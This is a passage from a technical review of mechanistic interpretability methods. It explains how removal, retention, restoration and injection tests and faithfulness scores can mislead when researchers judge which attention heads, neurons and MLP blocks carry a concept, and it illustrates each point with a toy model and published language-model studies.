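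They then asked the model to adopt the persona and zeroed high-scoring heads cumulatively, one layer at a time, throughout the prompt and response. GPT-4.1-mini rated how strongly each response showed the persona. The ratings dropped steeply as heads in layers 20, 15 and 19 were removed, but removing random heads did not cause a steep drop. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed the same pattern. The arithmetic of the residual stream doesn't guarantee this result, because the heads' output has to pass through later layers and many generated tokens before it affects a rating.

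Removing high-scoring heads in layers 24 and 18 made little difference. Izawa and colleagues expected this, since adding the persona direction in those layers had also had little effect. But they removed these heads last, when the ratings were already low and could not fall much further, so removing them first would be a better test.

Izawa and colleagues also checked that the removals hadn't simply broken the model. Coherence ratings and scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, stayed stable. Scores on IFEval, a test of instruction following, also stayed stable in Qwen for the removals in layers 20 and 15, but the paper doesn't make this claim for the later ones. The coherence ratings are the most convincing check. In the paper's own steering experiments, MMLU scores barely changed for most personas even when the text had become incoherent, so a stable MMLU score is weak evidence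 that a model is unharmed.

The removals support a claim about style in general better than a claim about any one persona. The same three heads rank highest for evil and for humour, so removing the "evil heads" also removes the "humour heads". Izawa and colleagues call them Style Modulation Heads, which reflects this overlap. Heads that carry requests about tone from the system prompt to the response would pass the same test.

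Su and colleagues also measured behaviour, but with a stronger intervention than removal. They chose five heads in Gemma-2-2B-it for their alignment with a "French" direction and multiplied the heads' outputs by −1. The share of French questions that the model answered in French fell from 85.35% to 1.66%. Reversing an output removes its contribution and adds an equal and opposite one, so the direct effect is twice that of replacing the output with zero. The result shows that these heads can control the language of the reply, but not that the model needs them to answer in French.

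Su and colleagues' experiment on an image classifier comes closer to being circular. For each label, they used the direction the model uses to compute that label's score as the concept direction. For "tabby cat", the heads they chose were mostly in the final layers. Reversing three heads per label reduced accuracy on the targeted label to roughly zero, but because so little computation comes after those heads, much of that effect follows from how they were chosen.

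### Components that are necessary for everything

A set can beat its random control and still have no special connection to the concept. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this on six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They ranked components with two methods, EAP-IG and RelP, which use gradients to estimate how much the answer would change if a component's activation came from a different prompt. A task's circuit was the set of components that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of its examples. Li and Subramani zeroed each circuit and computed

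necessity = (accuracy after random removal − accuracy after circuit removal) / intact accuracy.

The random set comes from outside the circuit and has as many heads and MLP blocks as the circuit, so that both removals take away the same capacity. If accuracy is 90% with the model intact, 75% without the random set and 30% without the circuit, the necessity is 0.5.

They also measured a specificity gap, which is the drop in accuracy on a task when its own circuit is removed, minus the average drop when another task's circuit is removed. The table gives averages over models and tasks.

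| Units | Ranking method | Necessity | Specificity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 0.11 | 5.4 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 0.49 | 29.4 |
| Neurons | RelP | 0.50 | 26.8 |

The first row matters most for removal tests. Removing the EAP-IG circuit for addition hurts addition far more than removing a random set does, but on average, removing another task's circuit hurts a task almost as much as removing its own. Li and Subramani found the same pattern when they replaced outputs with averages instead of zeros.

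The circuits are so unspecific because they share most of their components. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in all six EAP-IG circuits, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. One of the three shared heads placed 7.9 times as much attention on the marker that opens the text as on the rest of the prompt. Li and Subramani suggest that the shared MLP blocks do general work, such as turning tokens into a usable form or adjusting information about position. If so, sentiment, arithmetic and grammar all depend on these blocks, and removing one would reduce any contrast a researcher measures, even though the block computes nothing specific to the concept under test.

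The matched control can't always correct for this. In Gemma-2-2B, the top 10% for an addition problem is 24 components, and on average 23.7 of them are MLP blocks. The model has only 26 MLP blocks, so too few are left outside the circuit to build a random set of the same type. Some of the necessity measured for addition may come from comparing MLP blocks with attention heads.

Neurons were much more task-specific but less consistent across examples. A task's shared neurons made up only about 4% of the top-ranked neurons on a typical example, so they account for little of what the model uses on any one prompt. Some sets of larger components are also task-specific. When Li and Subramani removed only the components found in the addition circuit and not in another task's, addition lost 95% of its accuracy and the other tasks lost 25%. For the other five tasks, removing the exclusive components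 hurt unrelated tasks at least about as much as the task itself.

Li and Subramani measured task accuracy, but the same check works for a concept direction. After removing the top-ranked components for sentiment, researchers can measure the contrasts for sentiment and for unrelated concepts, each as a share of its intact value. If sentiment loses 60% and verb tense loses 55%, the components are necessary for sentiment, but most of their effect isn't specific to it. *Gathered, Not Admitted* applies a similar standard, which it calls selective necessity. It compares the accuracy lost on prompts that need a particular hidden variable with the accuracy lost on prompts in the same format that don't. Only one component's difference was clearly distinguishable from zero.

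## Keeping only the top-ranked components

A retention test reverses the removal test by replacing everything except the selected components. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) traced how GPT-2 Small picks the right name to complete a sentence. It included retention as a criterion called faithfulness, which requires the selected components to perform the task as well as the whole model does.

Papers also base claims of sufficiency on two other experiments, both of which leave the rest of the model running. "Sufficient" can therefore refer to any of three operations:

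- replacing every output outside the set while the model reads its normal prompt
- restoring the set's normal outputs in a run on a contrasting prompt, such as copying values from a positive review into a run on a negative one
- injecting an artificial signal into the set, such as a vector added to its outputs on a neutral prompt

Replacement shows whether the set can produce the concept without contributions from the rest of the model. Restoration shows whether the set's values carry the difference between two prompts when they are inserted into a working model. Injection shows only that changing the set's values can produce the effect.

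Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier circuit studies, of which four used replacement and three used restoration. They explain that the results can differ because outputs restored into a run on a contrasting prompt can travel through connections outside the set, whereas replacing everything outside the set blocks those routes.

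### Frozen and recomputed outputs

In the toy model, C has the highest attribution score, 6 out of a contrast of 7. If we keep only C and replace every other component's output with its average, A writes 0 on every prompt. C reads A, so it writes 0 too, and none of the contrast remains.

We could restore C's contribution by freezing it, which means recording its output in the intact run and inserting that value after replacing everything else. The contrast is then 6, or 86% of the original, but 6 is also C's attribution score. The retained contrast always equals the sum of the selected components' scores, because freezing those components and replacing all the others leaves no component that can respond to the change. Removal tests are circular in the same way when there is no computation between the removed components and the readout.

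Keeping both A and C solves the problem without freezing. A supplies C's input, and C writes 3x. The contrast is then 8, higher than the intact model's 7, because E no longer writes against the concept.

The table compares these results with those from restoration. In restoration, we run the model on a negative prompt, replace the selected components' outputs with their outputs from a positive prompt, and let the other components recompute theirs. Full restoration raises the score from 0.5 to 7.5.

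| Selected set | Contrast retained, outputs recomputed | Contrast retained, outputs frozen | Rise in score when restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| C | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| A and C | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| A, B, C and E | 7 | 7 | 7 |

A and B fully pass the restoration test but retain only 4 of 7 when we replace everything else. Restoration doesn't require C and E to be in the set, because they are still running and respond to A's restored value. A and C retain more than the whole contrast on their own, but they fall short in the restoration test because B still writes −1 for the negative prompt and E still cancels half of what C writes.

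The restoration column also matches the losses from removing the same components, because the toy model only adds outputs and multiplies them by constants. In a model with redundant components or thresholds, restoration and removal can give different results, as Heimersheim and Nanda showed with two-input circuits.

Restored values are always frozen, because they come from a run in which the whole model processed the other prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the consequence with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into "Prize". Restoring the neuron alone brings back the answer, because its value already reflects the head's work. A restoration test can therefore succeed when only a cross-section of the circuit is restored, while a replacement test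 with recomputed outputs requires keeping every stage.

For a concept direction, whether to freeze the kept heads or let them recompute depends on the claim being tested. Researchers can freeze the heads to test whether they write sentiment when they receive their normal inputs, but the heads' attribution scores already measure this. To test whether the heads compute sentiment from the text, researchers have to let them recompute.

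### Injecting an emotion

Wang and colleagues, whose removal tests on emotion directions appear in the previous section, used injection to argue for sufficiency. They deleted the prompt's instruction to reply in a particular emotion, then added a signal to selected neurons and heads at the last token. For each emotion, the signal was the average difference between a component's activation under that emotion and its mean activation over all six emotions.

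They first applied this to the top-ranked components in every layer and measured the internal emotion score, which rose quickly with the first few components and then levelled off. Next they assembled a circuit for each emotion, allotting it 560 components, an average of ten per attention or MLP layer. They allotted more components to layers with more influence on the final emotion direction.

Injecting the signal into these circuits made Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct express the target emotion in 99.65% of its replies to new scenarios, according to GPT-4o-mini's ratings. Steering, which adds the emotion direction to the whole residual stream in layers 11 to 20, achieved 91.22%, and asking for the emotion achieved 98.96%. Much of the circuits' advantage over steering comes from surprise, which the circuits produced in 100% of replies and steering in 67.71%. Over the other five emotions, the circuits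 averaged 99.6% and steering 95.9%.

Wang and colleagues' experiment supports the claim that a suitable signal in the circuit's components is enough to make this model write emotionally while the rest of the model runs normally. This is weaker than their conclusion that the components are "not only necessary but also sufficient" to drive emotional expression. They never replaced the components outside the circuit, which may contribute much to turning the signal into an angry or joyful sentence. A retention test would leave the instruction in the prompt, replace all the other components' outputs with their averages over the six emotions, and check whether the reply still expressed the right emotion.

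The injected signal may also be stronger than the natural one, even though each component receives only its average difference. In the toy model, the score is 4 on a neutral prompt, where x is 0. The average difference on positive prompts is 1 for A and 3 for C. If we add both, A writes 1, C writes 6 (3 in response to A and the injected 3), and E writes −3. The score rises to 8, higher than the 7.5 of a real positive prompt, although B contributes nothing. Wang and colleagues inject into many layers in a single run, so their later components can also receive the same signal twice.

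The comparison with steering doesn't show that the chosen components are special either. That would require measuring how often the model expresses the emotion when an equally strong signal goes into other components. Wang and colleagues did test injections into random components and found a negligible effect on the internal score, but random neurons are as weak a baseline here as in the removal tests.

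Their results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct are the strongest evidence that the top-ranked components are not always sufficient. The table shows how often the model expressed each emotion when they asked for it and when they injected the signal into the circuit at twice the strength they used for Llama.

| Emotion | Asked for in the prompt | Injected into the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 95.8% | 18.3% |
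| Fear | 93.5% | 40.6% |
| Sadness | 87.3% | 56.7% |
| Happiness | 90.8% | 86.7% |
| Surprise | 94.2% | 94.8% |
| Disgust | 88.3% | 100% |

Qwen can write angrily when a user asks it to, so the injection must either lack something the instruction provides or fail to overcome something the instruction switches off. Wang and colleagues suggest that safety training makes the model resist steering towards negative emotions. Injecting sadness worked for 96% of prompts with negative events but only 32% of those with positive ones, so the result also depends on how the rest of the model processes the event.

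The internal score seems to be a poor substitute for checking the text for emotion. When Wang and colleagues injected a signal into 128 neurons per layer in Qwen, the score rose by about the same amount for anger (231) and happiness (225). In the circuit experiment, however, happiness appeared in the text almost five times as often as anger. This comparison is rough because the two experiments used different components and strengths.

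Injection can still narrow down where steering acts. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, found that 28–48% of upstream components retained 88–101% of a refusal-steering effect.

### Signals outside the natural range

An injection can succeed because its signal is much larger than anything the model normally produces. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested this with a sparse-autoencoder feature in Gemma-2-2B-IT that tends to be active when a question names something the model doesn't know about. Earlier work had made the model decline to answer by adding the feature's direction to the residual stream. When Che and Li reproduced the effect, the model declined 79% of questions about unfamiliar entities, up from 33%.

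They then set the feature to chosen values at the last token of the entity's name. A value near the top of its natural range raised the share by 1.5 points, which was not clearly different from zero. A value above any they had seen on unedited prompts raised it by 12 points. These two edits differed only in size, so at this token the feature had a clear effect only outside its natural range. The original steering had a still larger effect, perhaps because it also changed every later token in the prompt.

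Che and Li also ran a restoration test. They paired questions about known and unknown entities and copied the feature's value from the unknown case into the known one. This reproduced only 12% of the natural difference in how often the model declined to answer, and again the effect was not clearly different from zero. So although steering the feature could raise the rate by 46 points, its ordinary values accounted for little, if any, of the difference.

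Che and Li got a strong positive result from the same kind of test. They took 147 features that earlier researchers had linked to subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M and copied the features' values from a singular prompt into a plural one. This reproduced 95% of the difference in the model's preference between singular and plural verbs. Copying in the other direction removed 95% of the difference, so this set did well on both restoration and removal.

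Restoration and removal gave opposite results for another representation. Che and Li fitted difference-of-means directions that separate known from unknown entities in two models:

| Model | Difference reproduced by restoring | Difference lost by removing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 89% | 7% |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 27% | 61% |

In Llama, the direction's value at one token is nearly enough to make the model decline, but the model barely depends on it there, perhaps because the information also reaches the output by another route or because later components compensate for the removal. In Gemma, the value matters but isn't enough on its own. These tests altered directions and features instead of heads or MLP blocks, but researchers who select components face the same problem. Even if a set of components restores the concept perfectly, other sets may do so too, and researchers can't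 rule this out without a removal test.

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, raise a more theoretical objection to injection. They prove that, under assumptions that fit ordinary trained models, adding a steering vector almost surely puts the residual stream into a state that no prompt can produce.

The theorem concerns only exact matches, which limits its force as an objection. Only finitely many prompts fit in a model's context window, so they produce a finite set of states in a continuous space, and almost any edit, however small, produces a state outside that set. Replacement and restoration also combine outputs that may never occur together in a normal run. Che and Li measured the size of an injected signal relative to natural variation. That ratio is a more useful guide to whether the result is evidence about the model's normal computation.

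### What the test leaves intact for free

Even when researchers replace the components outside the top-ranked set, they often leave some parts of the model intact, whether or not the ranking selected them. Those parts may account for much of the retained result.

These tests often exempt early layers from ablation. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) studied how Pythia-70M matches verbs to their subjects. They replaced everything outside their circuits with averages, but only from layer 2 onwards. Components in earlier layers typically respond to specific words, and the test prompts contained words that were not in the prompts used to find the circuits. Without the exemption, a circuit could fail just because it had no detector for a new noun.

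*Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) follows a similar practice for sentences that can lead readers to a wrong first interpretation. Its tests keep the embeddings and layer 0 in Pythia, and layers 0 to 2 in Gemma-2-2B. Even with these layers kept, the Gemma circuits reproduced only 7% and 23% of the model's preference for the correct reading on two types of sentence.

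These exemptions are reasonable if the claim is about what happens after the model has recognised the words. They are riskier when sentiment is read at an adjective, because the embedding already contains part of the contrast. A retention test that leaves the first few layers intact may preserve a large contrast even if it keeps none of the selected components.

Exempting attention from ablation leaves much more of the model intact. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, looked for MLP neurons that help Llama-3-8B solve the same sum whether it is written as an equation, a word problem or a line of Python. They ranked neurons separately for each format and kept those that ranked highly in all three. In the retention test, they replaced the other MLP neurons from layer 16 onwards with their averages, but left all the attention heads and the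 MLP neurons in layers 0 to 15 unchanged.

For addition and subtraction, performance approached that of the intact model with about 100–500 neurons per layer, out of more than 14,000. In one place, Naganna and colleagues limit their claim, calling the neurons sufficient "within the late-layer MLPs" while attention and earlier layers stay intact. In their conclusion, they drop that condition and call the neurons necessary and sufficient for correct computation. But attention has to bring the numbers to the final token before these neurons can use them, and in a word problem the model must also determine which operation to perform. The experiment leaves all the attention involved in these steps intact.

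Naganna and colleagues' choice of baseline makes it harder to see how much performance comes from components the test leaves intact. They measure how far the retained neurons recover performance from a baseline in which every head and every MLP neuron has its average output, but the test starts with all the heads and half the layers working. Suppose the intact model scores 1, the fully replaced model scores 0.2, and replacing only the late MLP neurons leaves a score of 0.6. Keeping none of the late MLP neurons would then give a faithfulness of 0.4/0.8, or 50%. If the selected neurons raise the score to 0.9, their reported faithfulness is 0.7/0.8, or 88%, but measured from 0.6 they recover only 0.3/0.4, or 75%.

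These numbers are invented, so the real inflation could be smaller or larger. The paper's random control partly deals with this problem, because the score for a random set of neurons is inflated in the same way, and the selected neurons consistently score higher. That comparison is better evidence for the ranking than the faithfulness score is.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had already run a stricter test on equations in the same model. They replaced every component outside their circuit, including the attention heads, and used a baseline with everything replaced. The circuit, which consists of a few heads and most of the MLP blocks, reproduced 96% of the model's performance on average. Performance remained high when they kept only about 200 neurons (1.5%) per layer in the middle and late MLP blocks. These results support a broader claim than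 the later study's test does, but only for four-token prompts such as "226 − 68 =".

Naganna and colleagues also ran a restoration test on arithmetic problems that the model solved in one format but got wrong in another. They copied the shared neurons' activations at the final token from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction, while copying random neurons corrected almost none. The copied activations clearly carry enough information to produce the right answer. But they came from a run in which the whole model had already solved the problem, so the test doesn't show that these neurons could calculate the answer by themselves.

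The kept components can also look more sufficient than they are if researchers replace the other components' outputs only at the final token, because attention can still read what those components wrote at earlier tokens. In GPT-2 Small, this test could make the later sentiment heads look sufficient, even though they depend on what heads 7.1 and 7.5 wrote on "movie". Replacing outputs at every token would expose this dependence.

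Researchers can directly measure how much of the contrast comes from the parts exempt from replacement by running the retention test with an empty set. They keep every exemption, replace all the candidate components, and record the contrast. If 5 of the original 7 units of contrast remain, a set that retains 6 has added only 1.

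## Faithfulness curves and what their numbers mean

The usual faithfulness score subtracts whatever survives when we keep none of the candidate components:

F = (m(set) − m(nothing kept)) / (m(model) − m(nothing kept))

Here m is the quantity being tested. In circuit studies it is usually the difference between the logits of a right and a wrong answer, but for a concept direction it is the contrast. Suppose the contrast is 7 in the intact model, 5 when no components are kept, and 6 when only the selected set is kept. Then F is (6 − 5)/(7 − 5), or 0.5. Dividing 6 by 7 would instead give 0.86.

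The same ratio works for removal tests:

R = (m(everything except the set) − m(nothing kept)) / (m(model) − m(nothing kept))

A good set has F close to 1 and R close to 0. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) call R "completeness", although a stricter definition also requires tests on subsets of the selected components.

If no component read another's output, F and R would always add up to 1, because each component would contribute its attribution score to either F or R. In the toy model, they add up to only 0.57 when C is the component kept or removed. Keeping only C gives an F of 0 because C contributes nothing without A. Removing only C gives an R of 0.57 because E stops writing when C is gone. Reporting both ratios is therefore more informative than reporting either one.

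### The shape of the curve

A ranking has no natural cut-off, so researchers compute F for the top k components at many values of k and plot the results. For the toy model, we use averages as replacement values and let the kept components recompute their outputs. Keeping only C gives an F of 0. Adding A raises F to 1.14, and adding B raises it to 1.43. E writes against the concept, so adding it lowers F to 1.00, where it stays when we add D. On the removal curve, R only falls, from 0.57 without C to 0.29 without C and A, and to 0 without C, A and B.

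The F of 1.43 shows that the set of C, A and B is missing something, even though its R of 0 suggests that it is complete. The kept components produce too much contrast without E to oppose them. R can be even more misleading for smaller sets. Removing just A and B also gives an R of 0, although that set leaves out C, which has the largest attribution score.

A value above 1 is therefore a sign that the set is missing components that oppose the output, not that it is an especially good explanation. In an early example from *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, 65 sparse-autoencoder features in Pythia-70M had a faithfulness of 3.48 on one type of ambiguous sentence. The paper attributes this to the set lacking many features that favour the opposite reading. Lowering the threshold for including features brought the value towards 1, but not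 steadily.

Reporting the smallest set that reaches some threshold, such as 0.95, is risky because curves can rise past 1 and then fall back. In the toy model, that rule would select A and C but miss B and E, even though removing either B or E changes the contrast.

### Two ways to measure the area

Comparing whole curves requires a summary number. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, propose two. Both treat k as the proportion of the model that the set retains, from 0 to 1:

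- The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, ∫ F dk, and higher is better.
- The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, ∫ |1 − F| dk, and 0 is best.

CPR rewards a method for finding components that promote a behaviour, so leaving out components that oppose it improves the score. CMD penalises values above 1 as much as values below it, so it is better for explaining everything the model does to produce a result. For a concept direction, the choice depends on the claim. A researcher looking for components that write sentiment could use CPR, but explaining why the contrast is 7 and not 10 requires CMD, because the explanation has to include E.

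The choice of measure also affects how to rank components. A signed ranking puts components that write against the concept last, while an absolute ranking places them by the size of their effect. The table compares four rankings of the toy model's components, two by attribution score and two by the loss from removing each component alone. Ties are in alphabetical order.

| Ranking | Order | F for k = 1 to 5 | CPR | CMD |
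|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution score, signed | C, A, B, D, E | 0, 1.14, 1.43, 1.43, 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Attribution score, absolute | C, E, A, B, D | 0, 0, 0.71, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Removal loss, signed | A, C, B, D, E | 0.29, 1.14, 1.43, 1.43, 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.44 |
| Removal loss, absolute | A, C, E, B, D | 0.29, 1.14, 0.71, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.33 |

Of the two rankings by removal loss, the signed one has the better CPR and the absolute one has the better CMD. The absolute ranking by attribution score does worst on both measures because it adds C and E before A, which supplies their input.

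The gap between the two measures can be very large in real models. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a public competition on the benchmark. When Gemma-2-2B has to complete a sentence with the right name, the gradient-based method EAP-IG-inputs has a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04. No single curve can have both values, because a curve's average distance from 1 is at least as large as the distance of its average from 1. A CPR of 3.20 therefore implies a CMD of at least 2.20. The two numbers must describe different sets, probably one series chosen by signed score and another by absolute score, so they don't show that one small circuit both outperforms the model and matches it.

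A component's sign may also vary from prompt to prompt. Arad and colleagues describe an entry by Nikankin's team, which found that some connections helped on some samples of a task and hurt on others. The team resampled the training data, discarded connections whose sign was unstable, and filled part of each set with the top positive connections and the rest with the top connections by absolute value. The method's CMD was often among the best, at 0.01 to 0.04 on name completion in four models, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1-8B it was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for the best baseline.

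Both areas depend heavily on F for large sets. Mueller and colleagues measure F when a set contains 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the model's connections, and join the points with straight lines. The range up to 10% therefore covers a tenth of the horizontal axis, and the range from 50% to 100% covers half. A method that recovered nothing until it kept the whole model would have a CMD of about 0.75, close to the 0.68–0.75 they found for random rankings. The curve near 1% shows whether 1% of the model is enough, but the area barely depends on that part of the curve.

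Areas are also hard to compare across types of component. The benchmark counts a whole head or MLP block as all of its outgoing connections, so keeping one uses much more of the size budget than keeping a single connection. Mueller and colleagues think this is why rankings of whole components score poorly.

Neither area uses R, and Mueller and colleagues explain in an appendix to *MIB* that they doubt it is a good test of whether a set is complete, because performance is easy to reduce without removing the whole circuit. They also included a small model trained to contain a known circuit, so they could check directly how often a method ranked a true connection above a false one. Patching each connection individually did so 28% of the time, worse than the 44% of a random ranking, although the same method had one of the best CMDs (0.02) on name completion in GPT-2 Small. The two results come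 from different models, and Mueller and colleagues ran this slow method on fewer examples, but the comparison shows why a good area on one model is weak evidence that a method finds the right parts in another.

### Small denominators and averages

F divides by the difference between the intact model and the empty set. When that difference is near zero, small errors in the contrast become large errors in F. This would be a problem for Palit and colleagues' truthfulness probe for Llama, which was barely better than guessing. If the difference is negative, the score's meaning reverses, so a set that makes the result worse can appear to help.

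CircuitKIT, a software library for finding and testing circuits (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026, *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*), marks the score as invalid in both cases instead of printing a number. It also reports negative scores unchanged, whereas a program that limited F to the range from 0 to 1 would print them as 0.

The order of averaging and dividing also matters. Arora and colleagues average m over prompts and then divide, while *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms* divides for each prompt and then averages. Suppose two matched pairs of prompts have intact differences in concept score of 10 and 0.1, the selected components retain 5 and 0.3, and the empty set gives 0 for both. Averaging first gives 5.3/10.1, or 0.52. Dividing first gives ratios of 0.5 and 3, which average 1.75. The components retain about half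 the total contrast, but dividing first makes them seem to produce too much because one pair has almost no contrast when the model is intact.

Averaging first is therefore safer for a concept direction, and natural because the contrast is already an average, but it can hide failures that cancel out. If a set retains half the contrast on some pairs and one and a half times the contrast on an equal number of others, F is 1.00. CMD also misses this if researchers compute F from averages before taking its distance from 1. Plotting the retained difference against the intact difference for every pair would show the failures without dividing by small numbers.

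### Circuits of a few hundred neurons

Arora and colleagues produced some of the best recent curves. They studied how Llama-3.1-8B matches verbs to subjects in four kinds of sentence, such as "The secretaries near the cars have". They ranked components on 300 pairs of singular and plural prompts for each kind, replaced everything outside the top k with averages, and measured F and R on 40 held-out pairs.

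Arora and colleagues tested how small a set could be for different choices of unit. Many earlier studies had treated each entry of an MLP block's output vector as a neuron. Arora and colleagues used the neurons inside the block instead and needed sets only about a hundredth of the size. They then switched the attribution method from integrated gradients to RelP. Integrated gradients, the usual choice, averages the gradient over several steps between two activations. RelP needs a single backward pass, in which it treats parts of the model such as attention weights and normalisation as fixed. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect F and R. That count treats the same neuron at two token positions as two units, and the model has roughly 459,000 neurons at each position.

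Arora and colleagues ran the tests on the original model, so RelP's linear approximation affects only how the neurons are ranked. Testing on held-out pairs also makes it unlikely that the chosen neurons matter only for the prompts used to rank them. However, the attention heads keep running, as in Naganna and colleagues' arithmetic test, and here they also run in the empty baseline. The result therefore shows only that very few neurons carry the MLP blocks' contribution to verb agreement.

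### The Sparse Transformer

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) tried the tests on a model they had built to be easy to interpret. It has five layers and was trained on short children's stories. Each MLP block has 8,192 neurons, but at most eight can be active at each token, which pushes neurons to specialise. For example, one neuron responds to verbs of planning and another to loud noises.

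For each of 16 prompts, Korznikov and colleagues searched for a small set of neurons behind the model's prediction of the next word. They define F as the word's probability with all other neurons set to zero, divided by its probability in the intact model. A second ratio divides the word's probability after removing the selected neurons by the same intact probability. Neither ratio subtracts an empty baseline. With 20 neurons, F averaged 1.01 and the second ratio had a median of 0.12.

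These averages look excellent, but the individual prompts vary widely:

| Next word | Intact probability | F with 20 neurons | Remainder without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| better | 99.7% | 1.000 | 0.003 |
| chase | 81.5% | 1.112 | 0.338 |
| mirror | 99.9% | 1.000 | 0.625 |
| door | 99.9% | 0.906 | 0.711 |

For "mirror", the 20 neurons reproduce the prediction perfectly, but removing them leaves the word with 62.5% of its original probability. Three neurons are enough for an F of 0.96, and removing those three leaves 90.5%. The 20 neurons are sufficient but far from necessary, probably because other pathways support the same word, as Korznikov and colleagues suggest. Even removing 50 neurons doesn't bring the remainder for "mirror" down to 0.2. The mean remainder over all 16 prompts is 0.20, well above the median, because a few prompts have high remainders.

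Using probabilities also hides overshooting. When the intact model gives a word a probability of 99.9%, F can't exceed 1.001, however strongly the selected neurons promote that word. A concept score has no such ceiling, so a similar set of neurons could have an F well above 1 when F is measured on a contrast.

The way the neurons were selected and the choice of control also make the results look stronger than they are. Korznikov and colleagues searched for each set of neurons on the same prompt they used to test it, so F is high partly because the search was designed to make it high. As a control, they removed 11 random neurons for the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", which left the probability of "eat" at 99.8% of its original value. But at most 400 of the model's 40,960 neurons can be active over ten tokens, so a random set of 11 would contain no active neurons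 about nine times out of ten. A fairer control would draw the random neurons from those active on the prompt.

### What a good score predicts

A high F predicts that the same set will retain the same result on similar prompts with the same replacement values. Researchers often hope the set will also tell them other things, such as which parts of a model they can safely delete. Seth and colleagues provide some evidence on this, because they used CircuitKIT both to score circuits and to change models.

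The library computes F in two ways. The patching version replaces activations outside the circuit with those from a contrasting prompt, while the ablation version replaces them with a constant (zero in these experiments). Both use the intact model's result on the contrasting prompt as the baseline, so in the ablation version an F of 0 doesn't correspond to an empty circuit.

On name completion in GPT-2 Small, circuits from three related gradient methods all had a patching score of 1.00, but their ablation scores were 0.88, 0.70 and 0.22. The difference was larger for a circuit that Seth and colleagues found for refusing harmful requests in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which scored 0.85 with patching and −2.61 with ablation. With the other components set to zero, the model's measured preference for refusing a harmful request fell below the intact model's preference for refusing a harmless one. Each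 of these circuits keeps about 70% of the heads and MLP blocks, so even a perfect score doesn't show whether a much smaller set would work.

Seth and colleagues then compared patching scores with the effects of pruning. For each of ten ranking methods, they removed the 30% of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct that the method ranked least important and measured how much of its accuracy the model kept on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Methods with higher patching scores tended to preserve less accuracy, with a rank correlation of −0.78. Pruning by IBCircuit, a method that learns which components to keep, preserved 98.6% of the original accuracy. Pruning by EAP-IG preserved only 57.1% despite a strong patching score, not much more than the 51.9% preserved by random pruning.

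The correlation comes from ten methods, one model, one task and one random seed, and Seth and colleagues say that its sign changes across tasks in their wider set of experiments. It therefore doesn't show that faithful circuits are bad guides to pruning in general, only that a good score can't replace testing the pruned model.

One possible reason is that patching and pruning treat constant outputs differently. In the toy model, patching D's constant output from a contrasting prompt changes nothing, so a set without D can have a perfect F on the contrast. Pruning D sets that output to zero, which makes a fixed probe useless. A language model may need many such constant outputs to work at all, even though they don't distinguish one answer from another.

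The results for quantisation, which stores weights with fewer bits, fit this explanation loosely. Seth and colleagues used each ranking to choose which components to keep at higher precision. Across nine ranking methods, the patching score didn't significantly predict how much accuracy remained (correlation 0.23), but the ablation score did (0.73). They suggest that ablation, which replaces outputs with zero, is closer to the damage quantisation does than patching, which swaps in activations from another prompt. If so, a faithfulness score better predicts the effect of a planned change when its replacement values resemble that change.

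## What to put in place of a removed output

Later components still read the residual stream after a researcher removes an earlier component's output, so the researcher has to replace that output with something, even if it is zero. The usual replacements are zero, an average, the value from another prompt and a fitted constant. Each removes a different part of what a component writes, so they can give different results for the same component.

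The table shows this for components C and D of the toy model. C has the largest attribution score, and D writes 4 on every prompt. The fixed probe classifies a prompt as positive if its score is above 4.

| Replacement | Score, positive prompt | Score, negative prompt | Contrast | Fixed probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 0.5 | 7 | 100% |
| D with zero | 3.5 | −3.5 | 7 | 50% |
| D with its average (4) | 7.5 | 0.5 | 7 | 100% |
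| C with its average (0) | 6 | 2 | 4 | 100% |
| C with its value from the opposite class | 4.5 | 3.5 | 1 | 100% |

### Zero, averages and other prompts

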